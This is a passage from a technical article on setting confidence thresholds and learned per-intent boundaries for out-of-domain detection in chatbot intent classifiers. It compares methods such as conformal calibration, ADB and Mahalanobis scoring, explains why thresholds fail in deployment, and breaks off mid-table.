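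Developers have asked the platforms for a good threshold value without getting one. In *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, a thread on Rasa's forum, a user with a threshold of 0.7 found that some valid requests scored around 0.6. The reply called the choice "an open research question" that depends on the user's data. Rasa used to advise running the classifier on a test set and comparing its confidence on correct and incorrect predictions. That advice is sound, but the test set has to include out-of-domain inputs if the threshold is meant to reject them.

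### Choosing an error rate instead of a score

Conformal calibration lets a developer choose a tolerable rate of false rejection and calculates the threshold from that rate. It works with any score and needs only in-domain inputs that were not used to build the classifier.

Suppose there are n such inputs and the developer will tolerate a false rejection rate of α. The calculation sorts their scores from lowest to highest and finds

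k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

The threshold is the k-th lowest score among the held-out inputs, and the system accepts any input that scores at or above it. With 199 held-out inputs and a tolerance of 5%, k is 0.05 × (199 + 1) = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

The guarantee comes from ranking a new known input by score along with the original 199. Its score falls below the threshold only if it is among the ten lowest of the 200. If the new input is equally likely to take any position, the chance of a false rejection is therefore 10 in 200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this chance. The scores don't need to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

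Conformal calibration is close to the rule that accepts 95% of validation inputs, but it adds a correction that matters for small samples. With 20 validation inputs, the 95% rule rejects one of them and sets the threshold at the second-lowest score. A new known input then has a 2 in 21 chance of rejection, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%. Conformal calibration sets the threshold at the lowest score, which reduces the chance to 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

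With fewer than 19 inputs and a tolerance of 5%, k is zero, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to accept everything. The banking assistant's six known inputs are too few. Setting the threshold at their lowest score, 0.70, would guarantee a false rejection rate of at most one in seven, or 14.3%, rather than 5%.

The guarantee applies to the average false rejection rate over possible sets of held-out inputs. With 199 held-out inputs, the actual rate for a particular threshold would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%, and with 1,999 it would be within about half a point. The rate is also an average over intents. If ten intents are equally common, a system could reject half the requests for one and none for the others and still meet the 5% target.

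To protect each intent separately, a developer can repeat the calculation for each one, using the scores that its own held-out inputs get for that intent. The classifier then accepts an input if its score for any intent reaches that intent's threshold. At a 5% tolerance, this takes at least 19 held-out inputs per intent, or 2,850 for the 150 intents in CLINC150. The dataset's validation set has just enough, with 20 per intent.

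The counting argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out inputs and the new one is equally likely. Random messages from the same stable traffic satisfy this, but examples that a developer wrote before launch usually don't, because customers use different words. The guarantee can also fail when customers' requests change. *Calibrated interval semantics*, from the documentation of the Calibrated Explanations software package, lists the same assumption for the package's probabilities, along with the need for held-out data.

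Conformal calibration does not limit false acceptance because it uses no out-of-domain scores. With a threshold of 0.62, the system would reject every out-of-domain input if they all scored below 0.5 and accept every one if they all scored above 0.7, and the 5% guarantee would hold in both cases. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a threshold that accepted 95% of known banking requests could still accept more than half of the unsupported ones.

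A developer could run the same calculation on out-of-domain inputs to limit false acceptance. This requires a sample exchangeable with the out-of-domain inputs that users will send, which is very difficult to collect before launch.

### What developers gain and what they have to maintain

A hand-set threshold lets a developer treat some intents more strictly than others. Suppose the error rates in the cost example apply to each intent, and 10% of the inputs closest to each intent are out-of-domain. If a mistaken transfer is 50 times as harmful as a false rejection, "transfer money" should have the strict threshold. If showing a balance by mistake is no more harmful than a false rejection, "check balance" should have the loose one. The developer also has to check what happens to an input that fails the "transfer money" threshold, because some systems then pass it to a lower-scoring intent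 with a lower threshold.

The threshold is also easy to inspect and change. API7 provides a test page that shows a prompt's similarity to each route and whether it reached the threshold, so a developer can see why the gateway rejected the prompt. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, but it affects every input near the cut-off, so lowering it to fix one false rejection may cause several false acceptances.

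Developers can make a more targeted correction by adding an example of what to reject. Dialogflow CX stores these examples in a "default negative intent". Google Cloud's example is a room-booking assistant that might mistake "I'd like to buy a book about rooms" for a booking request. Adding that sentence to the negative intent can prevent the error without changing the threshold. But a negative example that helps one intent can harm another, and adding thousands can interfere with ordinary matching. Google Cloud also advises developers to review the list regularly, since the assistant may later support a request on it.

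Choosing a good threshold takes labelled data, and small samples give only rough estimates. If the true false acceptance rate is 10%, a test with 100 out-of-domain inputs will usually measure a rate between 4% and 16%. That is precise enough to distinguish the strict threshold in the cost example from the loose one, but not to choose between thresholds of 0.81 and 0.82.

API7's calibration guide recommends testing representative texts first, then logging scores on real traffic before letting the system block anything. Its example uses a list of permitted customer-support topics and a threshold of 0.3. Support requests scored between 0.309 and 0.574, and off-topic ones scored no higher than 0.180. The threshold separated the two groups, but an order-status question passed by only 0.009. A threshold of about 0.245, halfway between the groups, would have given that question a wider margin, though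 a larger sample might have shown that the groups overlap.

The logs need to include accepted inputs as well as rejected ones, because a false acceptance doesn't appear in a list of rejections. Someone has to read and label a sample of both, and do it again when the encoder, examples or intents change, because a threshold that passed its tests can still fail in use. Most of the chatbot designers in Qian and colleagues' study kept the default threshold, so few teams seem to do this even once.

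Setting a separate threshold by hand for each intent multiplies the work. Collecting 100 out-of-domain inputs close to each of Banking77's 77 intents would mean finding and labelling 7,700 inputs. This is a good reason to consider learning each intent's boundary automatically, which some methods can do from known inputs alone.

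## How do learned, per-class boundaries work, and do they do better?

In published tests, learned boundaries do much better than an untuned softmax threshold and usually better than other methods that train only on known inputs. The size of the improvement depends on the dataset and on how well researchers ran the competing methods. The largest gains reported since 2024 are hard to trust because researchers used different tests for the new methods and the competing ones.

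Researchers use "adaptive" and "dynamic" for three different designs. A system can have a separate threshold for each intent, usually set once from the training data. It can adjust its decision for each input, for example by requiring a higher score when the wording is unusual. Or it can change its thresholds over time as traffic changes. Most of the research is on the first design, and none of the methods below changes its thresholds after launch.

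Updating a threshold over time requires fresh labels. Suppose a system without them resets its threshold every month to accept 95% of the inputs it accepted the month before. Even if the traffic never changes, it accepts 5% fewer inputs each month, and after 12 months it accepts only 54% of what it accepted at the start.

### Thresholds from each intent's statistics

A single threshold works badly when some intents are more spread out than others. Customers may ask for a balance in a few standard ways but describe a lost card in dozens of ways. A threshold that suits the first intent could reject many valid requests for the second.

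In 2017, Shu, Xu and Liu published Deep Open Classification (DOC), an early neural method with a threshold for each class. It replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so all the probabilities can be low at once. To set a class's threshold, DOC measures how far the probabilities of that class's training examples spread below the ideal value of 1. The threshold is three standard deviations below 1, with a minimum of 0.5. For example, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.85. A standard deviation of 0.2 would give 0.4, so DOC uses 0.5.

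These statistics describe only known inputs. Zhang and colleagues object that the statistics don't capture how known inputs differ from unknown ones, and that DOC does worse when both get similar probabilities.

DeepUnk (Lin and Xu, 2019) also changes how the encoder learns. Its margin loss pushes an input's cosine similarity to its own intent above its similarity to any other intent by a set amount. The standard local outlier factor algorithm then compares how densely known examples are packed around an input with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. An input 0.3 away from its nearest examples looks normal if those examples are about 0.3 apart, but unusual if they are 0.1 apart. DeepUnk therefore allows for some intents being more spread out than others, without having an explicit boundary for each one.

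### How ADB learns a radius

Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Decision Boundary (ADB), learns a ball around each intent and needs no out-of-domain examples. It first trains BERT to classify the known intents with an ordinary softmax loss, keeping all but the last layer fixed. It then averages each intent's embeddings into a centroid and learns a radius around it. Distances are Euclidean, so an embedding's length matters as well as its direction.

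A radius can't be negative, so the program learns an unrestricted number b and converts it with a function called softplus:

radius = log(1 + exp(b))

A b of 0 gives a radius of 0.69, and a b of 5 gives 5.01. Each b starts at a random value close to zero, so the balls start small.

The program then adjusts each radius to reduce the boundary loss. An example outside its intent's ball adds its distance from the centroid minus the radius. An example inside adds the radius minus its distance. Both cases reduce to one formula:

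loss = average of |distance − radius| over the training examples

Examples outside the ball push the radius outward, which reduces empirical risk. Examples inside pull it inward, which reduces open space risk.

After training, ADB rejects an input that lies outside every ball and otherwise returns the intent with the nearest centroid. When balls differ in size, this rule can return an intent whose ball doesn't contain the input. Suppose intent A has its centroid at 0 and a radius of 1, and intent B has its centroid at 5 and a radius of 4. An input at 2 is outside A's ball and inside B's, but ADB returns A because A's centroid is nearer.

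*Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter rule for ADB's successor. The successor finds the centroid nearest to the input and rejects the input if it lies outside that centroid's ball, so it rejects the input in the example. A system that considered only the intents whose boundaries the input meets, as API7's gateway does, would return B.

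### Why the radius should exclude half the examples

The average absolute distance to a set of numbers is smallest at their median. ADB's loss is therefore smallest when half of an intent's training examples lie inside the ball and half outside.

Suppose five examples are at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from their centroid. A radius of 3 gives a loss of 2.2, and a radius of 4 gives 2.4. A radius of 10 would contain all five examples, but its loss is 6. Training also moves the radius toward 3, because each step depends on the number of examples outside the radius minus the number inside. The radius stops moving when the two numbers are equal.

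ADB's balls must contain far more than half of the known test inputs. When 75% of the intents were known, ADB's F1 on known intents was 86.3% on Banking77 and 88.6% on CLINC150. Even with perfect precision, those scores require average recall of at least 76% and 79%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues write that the radius grows until it contains most of the known examples, but they don't discuss the median or explain how the radius grows past it. Early stopping seems an unlikely cause, since the radii start small and grow.

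Dropout is a more plausible explanation. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and it is among BERT's standard settings, most of which Zhang and colleagues adopted. This scatters the embeddings and can move them farther from the centroid. If an example is 3 units from its centroid and dropout moves it 3 units at right angles, the distance becomes 4.2. A radius at the median of these longer distances could contain most examples once dropout is off. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether dropout was active while they trained the radii, so this is a guess.

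ADB has no threshold for a developer to set, but its loss still reflects a choice about errors, because it weights training examples inside and outside the ball equally. If examples outside counted w times as much, the loss would be smallest when a fraction w/(1 + w) of the examples were inside. A weight of 19 would put 95% of them inside.

A developer could also multiply the learned radii by a constant. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ADB's successor and found that radii 1.25 times as large did slightly better when 75% of intents were known, but worse when 25% or 50% were. The best width therefore depends on how much of the traffic is out-of-domain, which a developer can't determine from known inputs alone.

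### ADB's results and its rivals

The table gives overall accuracy on Banking77 from the original ADB paper, with some intents hidden during training.

| Method | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.7% | 59.7% | 75.9% |
| DOC | 57.0% | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| DeepUnk | 64.2% | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| ADB | 78.9% | 78.9% | 81.1% |

ADB's 35-point lead over softmax confidence isn't decisive, because the softmax threshold was 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work and didn't tune. When only 25% of intents are known, three-quarters of the test inputs are out-of-domain, so a method that rejects too few inputs scores very low. A program that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 75.3%, higher than every rival in the paper and only 3.5 points below ADB. When 75% of intents are known, ADB's lead over softmax shrinks to 5 points.

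The softmax and DOC results also tended to improve when the classifiers had less training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this made the classifiers less confident, so they rejected more inputs. This is further evidence that the fixed threshold was too low for a well-trained classifier.

For the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues reran the methods they had compared with ADB on a shared software platform, and some scored much higher. On StackOverflow with 75% of intents known, DOC's out-of-domain F1 rose from 16.8% in the first paper to 65.3% in the second, while ADB's hardly changed, so ADB's lead over DOC fell from 57 points to 9.

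The next table averages out-of-domain F1 from the second paper over the three proportions of known intents.

| Method | Banking77 | CLINC150 | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, threshold 0.5 | 43.9% | 62.3% | 25.5% |
| DOC | 70.9% | 87.4% | 66.3% |
| DeepUnk | 65.1% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| ADB | 77.3% | 88.6% | 84.3% |
| DA-ADB | 79.3% | 89.8% | 85.4% |

ADB beats DOC, whose thresholds come from a simple formula, by only about a point on CLINC150, but by 6 points on Banking77 and 18 on StackOverflow. ADB also had higher average known F1 than DOC on all three datasets, so it didn't gain by rejecting more known inputs. These are good results for a method that trains only on known inputs, but on CLINC150 most of the improvement over the softmax baseline came from having any sensible threshold for each intent.

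DA-ADB, the successor, learns its radii in the same way but trains the encoder differently. For each training example, it measures the distances to the nearest centroid and the next nearest, and multiplies the embedding by

γ = exp(distance to next nearest − distance to nearest)

It then compresses the resulting length L to L²/(1 + L²), which is always below 1. If an embedding has length 1 and its two distances are 1 and 3, γ is 7.39 and the final length is 0.98. If the distances are 1 and 1.1, the final length is 0.55. The classifier's scores are proportional to this length, so an example halfway between two intents gets weaker scores and a larger training loss, and training concentrates on such examples.

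This raised average out-of-domain F1 by one to two points and helped most when few intents were known. With 75% of intents known, DA-ADB's overall accuracy was slightly below ADB's on Banking77 and slightly above it on the other two datasets.

### Two centroids for each intent

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, from July 2026, splits each intent's examples into two clusters, each with its own centroid and boundary, to allow for intents that people phrase in several distinct ways. It embeds the examples with MiniLM, without training the model further.

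The radius of a cluster is

r = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's examples to its centroid. For a new input, the program divides the distance to each centroid by that cluster's radius and takes the smallest result. It accepts the input if this number is at most 1. An input at a distance of 18 from a cluster with radius 20 scores 0.9, so the system accepts it. Small language models then choose the intent.

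The distance is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that divides the squared difference in each coordinate by the cluster's variance in that coordinate. This division accounts for most of the adaptation to each cluster. Apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, the average squared distance within any cluster equals the number of coordinates, which is 384 for MiniLM. The typical distance is therefore about 19.6, whether the cluster is compact or spread out. With λ = 1, every radius must be between about 19.6 and 27.7.

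The value of λ still has to be chosen. The paper sets it to 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other two datasets, with the help of out-of-domain samples. If distances followed a bell curve, a cluster's boundary would contain 69% of its training examples with λ = 0.5 and 84% with λ = 1. Choosing λ is therefore much like choosing a threshold, except that one number sets the width of every boundary.

The table compares the method with DA-ADB on Banking77.

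| Intents known | Method | Known F1 | Out-of-domain F1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Multi-cluster | 75.8% | 94.0% | 89.1% |
| 25% | DA-ADB | 73.1% | 86.6% | 81.2% |
| 50% | Multi-cluster | 74.9% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| 50% | DA-ADB | 82.5% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| 75% | Multi-cluster | 70.3% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| 75% | DA-ADB | 85.9% | 69.4% | 81.1% |

The multi-cluster method had the highest out-of-domain F1 in all nine combinations of dataset and proportion of known intents. But its overall accuracy was below DA-ADB's on all three datasets when 50% or 75% of intents were known.

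Most of that loss seems to come from the language models that choose the intent, not from the boundaries. With 75% of Banking77's intents known, about a quarter of the test inputs are out-of-domain, so an out-of-domain F1 of 86.5% means that false acceptances and false rejections together affect at most 8% of all inputs. The system got 22% wrong, so at least 14% of inputs, or nearly two-thirds of the errors, were known inputs assigned to the wrong known intent. The paper also attributes the loss to these models and suggests replacing them with a better classifier.

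The lead in out-of-domain F1 is uncertain for two reasons. First, DA-ADB's scores, like ADB's, seem to come from earlier work instead of a new run, so DA-ADB and the multi-cluster method probably weren't tested on the same inputs. All but one of DA-ADB's scores match the 2022 paper to the second decimal. Second, the remaining score, out-of-domain F1 on Banking77 with 50% of intents known, is 79.9% in the new paper but 81.9% in the table above.

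According to the paper, only the first stage rejects inputs, and that stage uses MiniLM. Using MiniLM in the later stages as well should therefore leave out-of-domain F1 unchanged, but in the paper's own experiment on StackOverflow with 25% of intents known, it fell from 94.5% to 86.9%. Either the later stages also reject inputs or something else changed between the two runs.

### Training on artificial out-of-domain inputs

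Another approach is to teach the classifier an extra "none of these" class from artificial examples. Zhan, Liang and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection via Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, make most of theirs by mixing the embeddings of two known examples from different intents:

outlier = θ × first embedding + (1 − θ) × second embedding

The program picks θ at random between 0 and 1. Mixing (4, 0) and (0, 4) with θ = 0.5 gives (2, 2), a point between the two intents. Other training outliers are real sentences from unrelated datasets of encyclopedia questions and of restaurant and film reviews. The classifier learns the known intents and the extra class together, so it needs no threshold.

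Zhan and colleagues tested each kind of outlier on CLINC150 with 25% of intents known.

| Outliers in training | Overall accuracy | Out-of-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | not given |
| Unrelated sentences | 37.6% | 36.9% |
| Mixed embeddings | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| Both | 88.4% | 92.4% |

The first row is low because a classifier without the extra class can't reject anything. Only 20% of the test inputs were known, so at 19.8% accuracy it classified nearly all of those correctly. Mixed embeddings helped far more than unrelated sentences, probably because the classifier learns from them where each intent ends. Unrelated sentences mostly teach it to reject inputs that are far from the known intents. Taking the unrelated sentences from Banking77 or StackOverflow instead changed accuracy by no more than a point.

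Mixing can also produce bad examples. When θ is close to 0 or 1, the outlier is almost identical to a known example but is labeled out-of-domain. Accuracy on Banking77 dropped noticeably when Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 mixed outliers per training batch instead of their usual 400. They suspect that some of the outliers fell inside known intents.

On CLINC150 with 25% of intents known, Zhan and colleagues' method matched ADB's out-of-domain F1 of 92.4% and had a higher F1 on known intents, 80.4% against 77.9%. It did worse than ADB on StackOverflow, where ADB's accuracy was 86.8%. Zhan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 68.7% for their method there, and Zhang and colleagues got 49.8% when they reran it.

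*Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) combines artificial outliers with a threshold in a system called DETER. DETER joins the embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose model from Google, and a version of RoBERTa trained to reconstruct sentences from damaged copies. Both encoders stay fixed while a small network learns the known intents and the extra out-of-scope class. DETER rejects an input if the extra class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below 0.7, the same threshold for every intent.

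DROID, by Rashwan and colleagues, is an extended version of DETER with the same main parts and the same threshold of 0.7. Both systems train only about 1.5 million parameters, compared with 125 million for Zhan and colleagues' classifier. They also have by far the highest published scores. With 75% of Banking77's intents known, out-of-domain F1 was 93.3% for DETER, 91.2% for DROID and 67.3% for ADB.

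Much of that gap could come from a difference in test sets. Both teams added 1,200 out-of-domain queries from CLINC150 to the Banking77 test set, but took ADB's score from a test without them, which had 760 out-of-domain inputs. If ADB had also been tested on the extra queries, most of which are far from banking, and had rejected them all, its out-of-domain F1 would have been between 84% and 89%.

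More seriously, the classifiers may have trained on utterances from the intents that the test was supposed to keep hidden. Zawbaa and colleagues write that "unselected intents" served as out-of-domain examples, and both papers list utterances from hidden intents under training data. There are 6,884 of these utterances for Banking77 with 25% of intents known. Training on them would have taught the classifiers to reject the hidden intents, an advantage ADB did not have. But Rashwan and colleagues also describe the hidden intents as held out for testing, so the tables may just be misleading.

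The known F1 scores depend heavily on one encoder. DETER's reconstruction model was trained on unlabelled text from CLINC150. Without that training, DETER's known F1 on Banking77 with 25% of intents known fell from 87.5% to 65.6%, below ADB's 70.9%. CLINC150 includes banking requests, which may explain why its text helped. DROID also has two known F1 scores for what appears to be the same setting, 85.0% in the main results and 90.8% in the comparison of encoders. Differences this large make these scores weak evidence that artificial outliers and a single threshold do better than a learned boundary for each intent.

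All these methods also need more work than stored examples do when a developer adds an intent. The extra class has to change because some inputs it covered now belong to a known intent. ADB can compute a new centroid and radius, but its encoder learned to separate only the old intents. For a chatbot whose intents change every week, the extra work could outweigh a gain of a few points of F1.

### Adjusting the decision for each input

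Qian and colleagues' detector lowers the classifier's confidence in inputs far from the training examples, which has the same effect as raising the threshold for those inputs.

A system can also keep its threshold unchanged and estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong, so that it can pass doubtful cases to a person. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, adapted a method for this from face recognition. Their classifier accepts an input if the input's cosine similarity to the closest intent centre reaches the threshold.

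The method measures two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from the position of the input's embedding, which may lie between two intents or near the edge of one. The second comes from the input's wording. The encoder predicts both an embedding and how far the true position might vary from it, and slang or vague phrasing should give a wider range. A small network combines the two measures to estimate the chance of an error.

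To test the estimates, Erlygin and Zaytsev removed the most doubtful decisions, up to half of the total, and measured how quickly F1 rose on the rest. A score of 1 means the wrong decisions were removed first, and 0 means the order was no better than random. The table gives the results on CLINC150 at two thresholds, a strict one that accepts 10% of out-of-domain inputs and a loose one that accepts 50%.

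| Measure of doubt | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Position among the intents | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Wording | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Position and wording combined | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The combined method was hardly better than measuring how close an input's score was to the threshold when the threshold was loose, but far better when it was strict. A strict threshold wrongly rejects more known requests, and a known request in unusual words can score so far below the threshold that its rejection looks correct.

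Some assistants ask users to confirm an intent when the score falls between two thresholds. They choose whom to ask by distance from the threshold, the measure that did little better than chance at the strict setting, so they would often question customers they had understood and turn away others without asking. The combined method might choose better, but its small network learns from labelled errors, including false acceptances, so a developer would again need out-of-domain examples.

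## Why does a threshold that passed its tests fail in use?

A threshold can fail because it is too high or too low, even though the scores still separate known inputs from out-of-domain ones. It can also fail because the scores no longer separate them as well. A customer sees the same wrong answers either way, but moving the threshold helps only in the first case.

### 97% on validation data, 52% on test data

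Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, measured how much a misplaced threshold can worsen results. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven datasets, with ten random seeds for each, and tested softmax, energy, cosine and Mahalanobis scores. For each score, they chose the threshold with the highest sum of accuracy on known intents and out-of-domain recall. They did this once on the validation set they had already used to tune the classifier, and once with a third of the known validation inputs held out and used only for the threshold.

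The table gives overall accuracy with the cosine score.

| Dataset | Validation, reused data | Test, reused data | Test, held-out data | Test AUROC, reused data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.0% | 52.3% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| ROSTD, requests to a voice assistant | 99.0% | 69.3% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| Banking77, 27 intents hidden | 93.0% | 52.5% | 83.1% | 93.5% |
| Small banking set | 99.7% | 77.7% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
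| Small credit-card set | 99.1% | 81.3% | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| Banking77, a quarter hidden | 96.6% | 36.3% | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| StackOverflow, a quarter hidden | 93.1% | 39.9% | 84.9% | 91.9% |

Holding data out changed test AUROC by at most 0.4 points, so the scores ranked inputs almost equally well with or without it. The thresholds set on reused data were too strict. On CLINC150, the out-of-domain F1 of 43.9% implies that the system rejected more than half of the known requests. On Banking77 with 27 intents hidden, rejecting every input would have given 51.0% accuracy, close to the 52.5% in the table.

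### Did the validation inputs match themselves?

Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier slightly overfitted the validation data during tuning. If so, its softmax scores should also have been better on validation data than on test data, but softmax AUROC was higher on validation data for only two of the seven datasets, by at most 1.5 points.

A more likely cause is how they computed the cosine score. They followed Zhou and colleagues, who score an input by its highest cosine similarity to any example in the validation set. Known validation inputs are in that set, unlike out-of-domain inputs, so each one matches itself and scores exactly 1 unless the program excludes that match.

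The results suggest that the program did not exclude these matches. With reused data, the cosine score's validation AUROC was 100.0% on all seven datasets, including Banking77, where near out-of-domain inputs are usually hard to detect. On the held-out inputs, it was between 91.5% and 99.5%.

Suppose the highest-scoring out-of-domain validation input has a similarity of 0.96. Any threshold above 0.96 and up to 1 then separates the out-of-domain inputs perfectly from the known ones, which all score 1. New customers' requests might score between 0.85 and 0.98 against the same examples, so most would fall below the threshold. The validation accuracy of 97.0% on CLINC150 therefore measured little more than how often the classifier picked the right intent.

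Mahalanobis distance has a milder version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues also estimate its centroids and covariance matrix from the validation set, so the estimates fit the validation inputs better than they fit new ones. With reused data, validation AUROC for this score was 100.0% on the three datasets with the fewest known validation inputs and at least 99.3% on the others.

Another clue is Khosla and Gangadharaiah's observation that, on CLINC150, no known validation input seemed to have a Mahalanobis score below −3,000, while many known test inputs did. Fitting on the validation set produces such a limit. In one dimension, an input's squared Mahalanobis distance is its squared deviation from the centroid divided by the average squared deviation of all n inputs in the fit. No single squared deviation can exceed their total, which is n times the average, so the squared distance can't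 exceed n. The same limit holds in any number of dimensions, and CLINC150 has 3,000 known validation inputs.

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, found the same fault in a cough detector. They estimated the centre and covariance of genuine coughs from validation recordings, then used the same recordings to choose a maximum Mahalanobis distance of 39.5. F1 fell from 82.0% on those recordings to 34.3% on the test recordings, because the average distance of a correctly detected cough rose from 30.8 to 44.7. They attribute this to the reuse of the validation data, but also conclude more broadly that thresholds don't transfer even between two halves of one dataset.

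The broader conclusion seems unnecessary. If the embeddings have 960 numbers, as in the standard large version of their MobileNetV3 model, the coughs used in the fit should have a typical distance of √960, or 31.0. For bell-shaped data and about 1,900 coughs in the fit, the typical squared distance of a new cough from exactly the same source is about

960 × 1,900 / (1,900 − 960) = 1,940

which gives a distance of 44.0. These figures are so close to the measured ones that reuse alone could explain the whole shift.

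If a developer tests a threshold on the same example texts the classifier stores, each text matches itself and the similarity scores are too high, so Aurelio AI's library warns against it. Holding some examples out for testing prevents this. If there are too few to spare, the developer can instead compare each example only with the others. Near-duplicates can still inflate the scores, because a copy with one word changed has almost the same effect as a self-match.

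### Manual thresholds against learned boundaries

With held-out data, hand-set thresholds did as well as learned boundaries or better. Khosla and Gangadharaiah compared Mahalanobis distance with ADB, which learns a ball around each intent. They ran ADB with RoBERTa and also report results for the original BERT version. The table gives test accuracy, and each row uses whichever version of ADB did better.

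| Dataset | Mahalanobis, reused data | Mahalanobis, held-out data | ADB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 83.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| ROSTD | 94.2% | 96.9% | 93.3% |
| Banking77, 27 intents hidden | 71.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Small banking set | 75.4% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| Small credit-card set | 85.6% | 93.7% | 87.2% |
| Banking77, a quarter hidden | 44.3% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| StackOverflow, a quarter hidden | 71.8% | 84.9% | 84.3% |

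The well-chosen threshold beat ADB on six of the seven datasets, though by less than one point on three of them. ADB had a slightly higher average F1 over all classes on three of the seven. The comparison also favours the threshold, because choosing it required out-of-domain validation examples, which ADB does not use. The threshold's three largest leads were on datasets with at least 600 of these examples.

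Setting the threshold manually therefore doesn't have to make a detector less robust. But a badly chosen threshold left detectors up to 39 points below ADB, while their best lead over ADB was 6.5 points. A team that keeps separate test data and has realistic out-of-domain examples can reasonably set its own threshold. For a team that has neither, ADB seems safer because the team doesn't have to set a threshold.

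A validation test without out-of-domain examples may not reveal that a threshold is too low. Rashwan and colleagues describe one procedure that tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02 and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on known intents. Raising the threshold can turn correct answers into rejections but can't make wrong answers correct, so a threshold of 0 always scores at least as well as any other. They also describe setting the threshold to accept a target share of known inputs, which guarantees that some inputs are rejected when the target is below 100%.

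### Teaching the classifier new intents

A threshold that was right at launch can fail after the developer updates the model. Prajapati and Pushp (2026), in *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, studied assistants that learn a household's own commands on a phone or speaker. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a set of intents, then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to teach it new ones from five examples each. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that adjust them.

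AUROC fell on all five benchmarks. The table shows averages over five seeds. HWU64, SNIPS and MASSIVE contain requests to voice assistants.

| Dataset | Softmax, before | Softmax, after | Mahalanobis, after | Mahalanobis, drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.4% | 88.6% | 97.0% | 0.4 |
| Banking77 | 87.3% | 80.6% | 87.8% | 2.7 |
| HWU64 | 86.6% | 76.9% | 86.8% | 2.3 |
| SNIPS | 94.5% | 68.7% | 87.4% | 9.1 |
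| MASSIVE | 84.2% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 2.7 |

A new threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. It can only trade false acceptances for false rejections. In the earlier banking example, "My wallet's gone" scored 0.70 and the unsupported question about a card limit scored 0.81, so any threshold that rejects the card question also rejects the wallet message. AUROC measures how often an unsupported message scores higher than a supported one. The share of such pairs rose from 3.6% to 11.4% on CLINC150 and from 5.5% to 31.3% on SNIPS.

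Prajapati and Pushp tested a procedure that resets the threshold from held-out known examples after each update. As expected, it recovered no AUROC. Changing the score from softmax to Mahalanobis distance did help. The improvement was clear on CLINC150, SNIPS and MASSIVE, but the confidence intervals overlapped slightly on Banking77 and HWU64. Mahalanobis distance added about 2.2 milliseconds per request on a single processor core.

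Much of the original drop came from the softmax score rather than from worse embeddings. When Prajapati and Pushp used Mahalanobis distance both before and after the update, refitting it each time, the drop on CLINC150 shrank from 7.8 points to 0.4. By that comparison, softmax accounts for about 95% of the drop on CLINC150 and about half on MASSIVE. The full drop still affects an assistant that uses softmax to reject inputs.

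On CLINC150, 68.1% of the false acceptances went to the five new intents, compared with 3.3% if they had been spread evenly over all intents. The classifier seems to have learned to favour the new intents too readily. The share fell to 30.2% with Mahalanobis scoring and an extra training constraint.

The training method probably made the problem worse. The LoRA training used only examples of the new intents, so nothing in it rewarded the model for keeping its old behaviour. When Prajapati and Pushp updated the whole encoder instead, at one-fiftieth of the learning rate, softmax AUROC on CLINC150 fell only to 94.7%. The accuracy they describe as preserved is accuracy on the new intents. Accuracy on the old ones fell by 8 to 31 points, and Mahalanobis scoring didn't reliably reduce that loss. A developer who still has the old examples could try including them in the training, which none of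 the paper's methods does.

A threshold is less likely to fail after an intent is added if the system compares inputs with stored examples through a fixed encoder. The existing similarities don't change, so under the nearest-example rule the system may accept more out-of-domain inputs but won't reject a request that it used to accept.

### Replacing the encoder

Replacing an encoder can make the old threshold meaningless, even if the new encoder ranks inputs better. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares six encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or more. The table shows how well each encoder's ranking agreed with the human ranking, and its results at a threshold of 0.8. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people rated at least 0.8.

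| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs accepted | Precision | Precision after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
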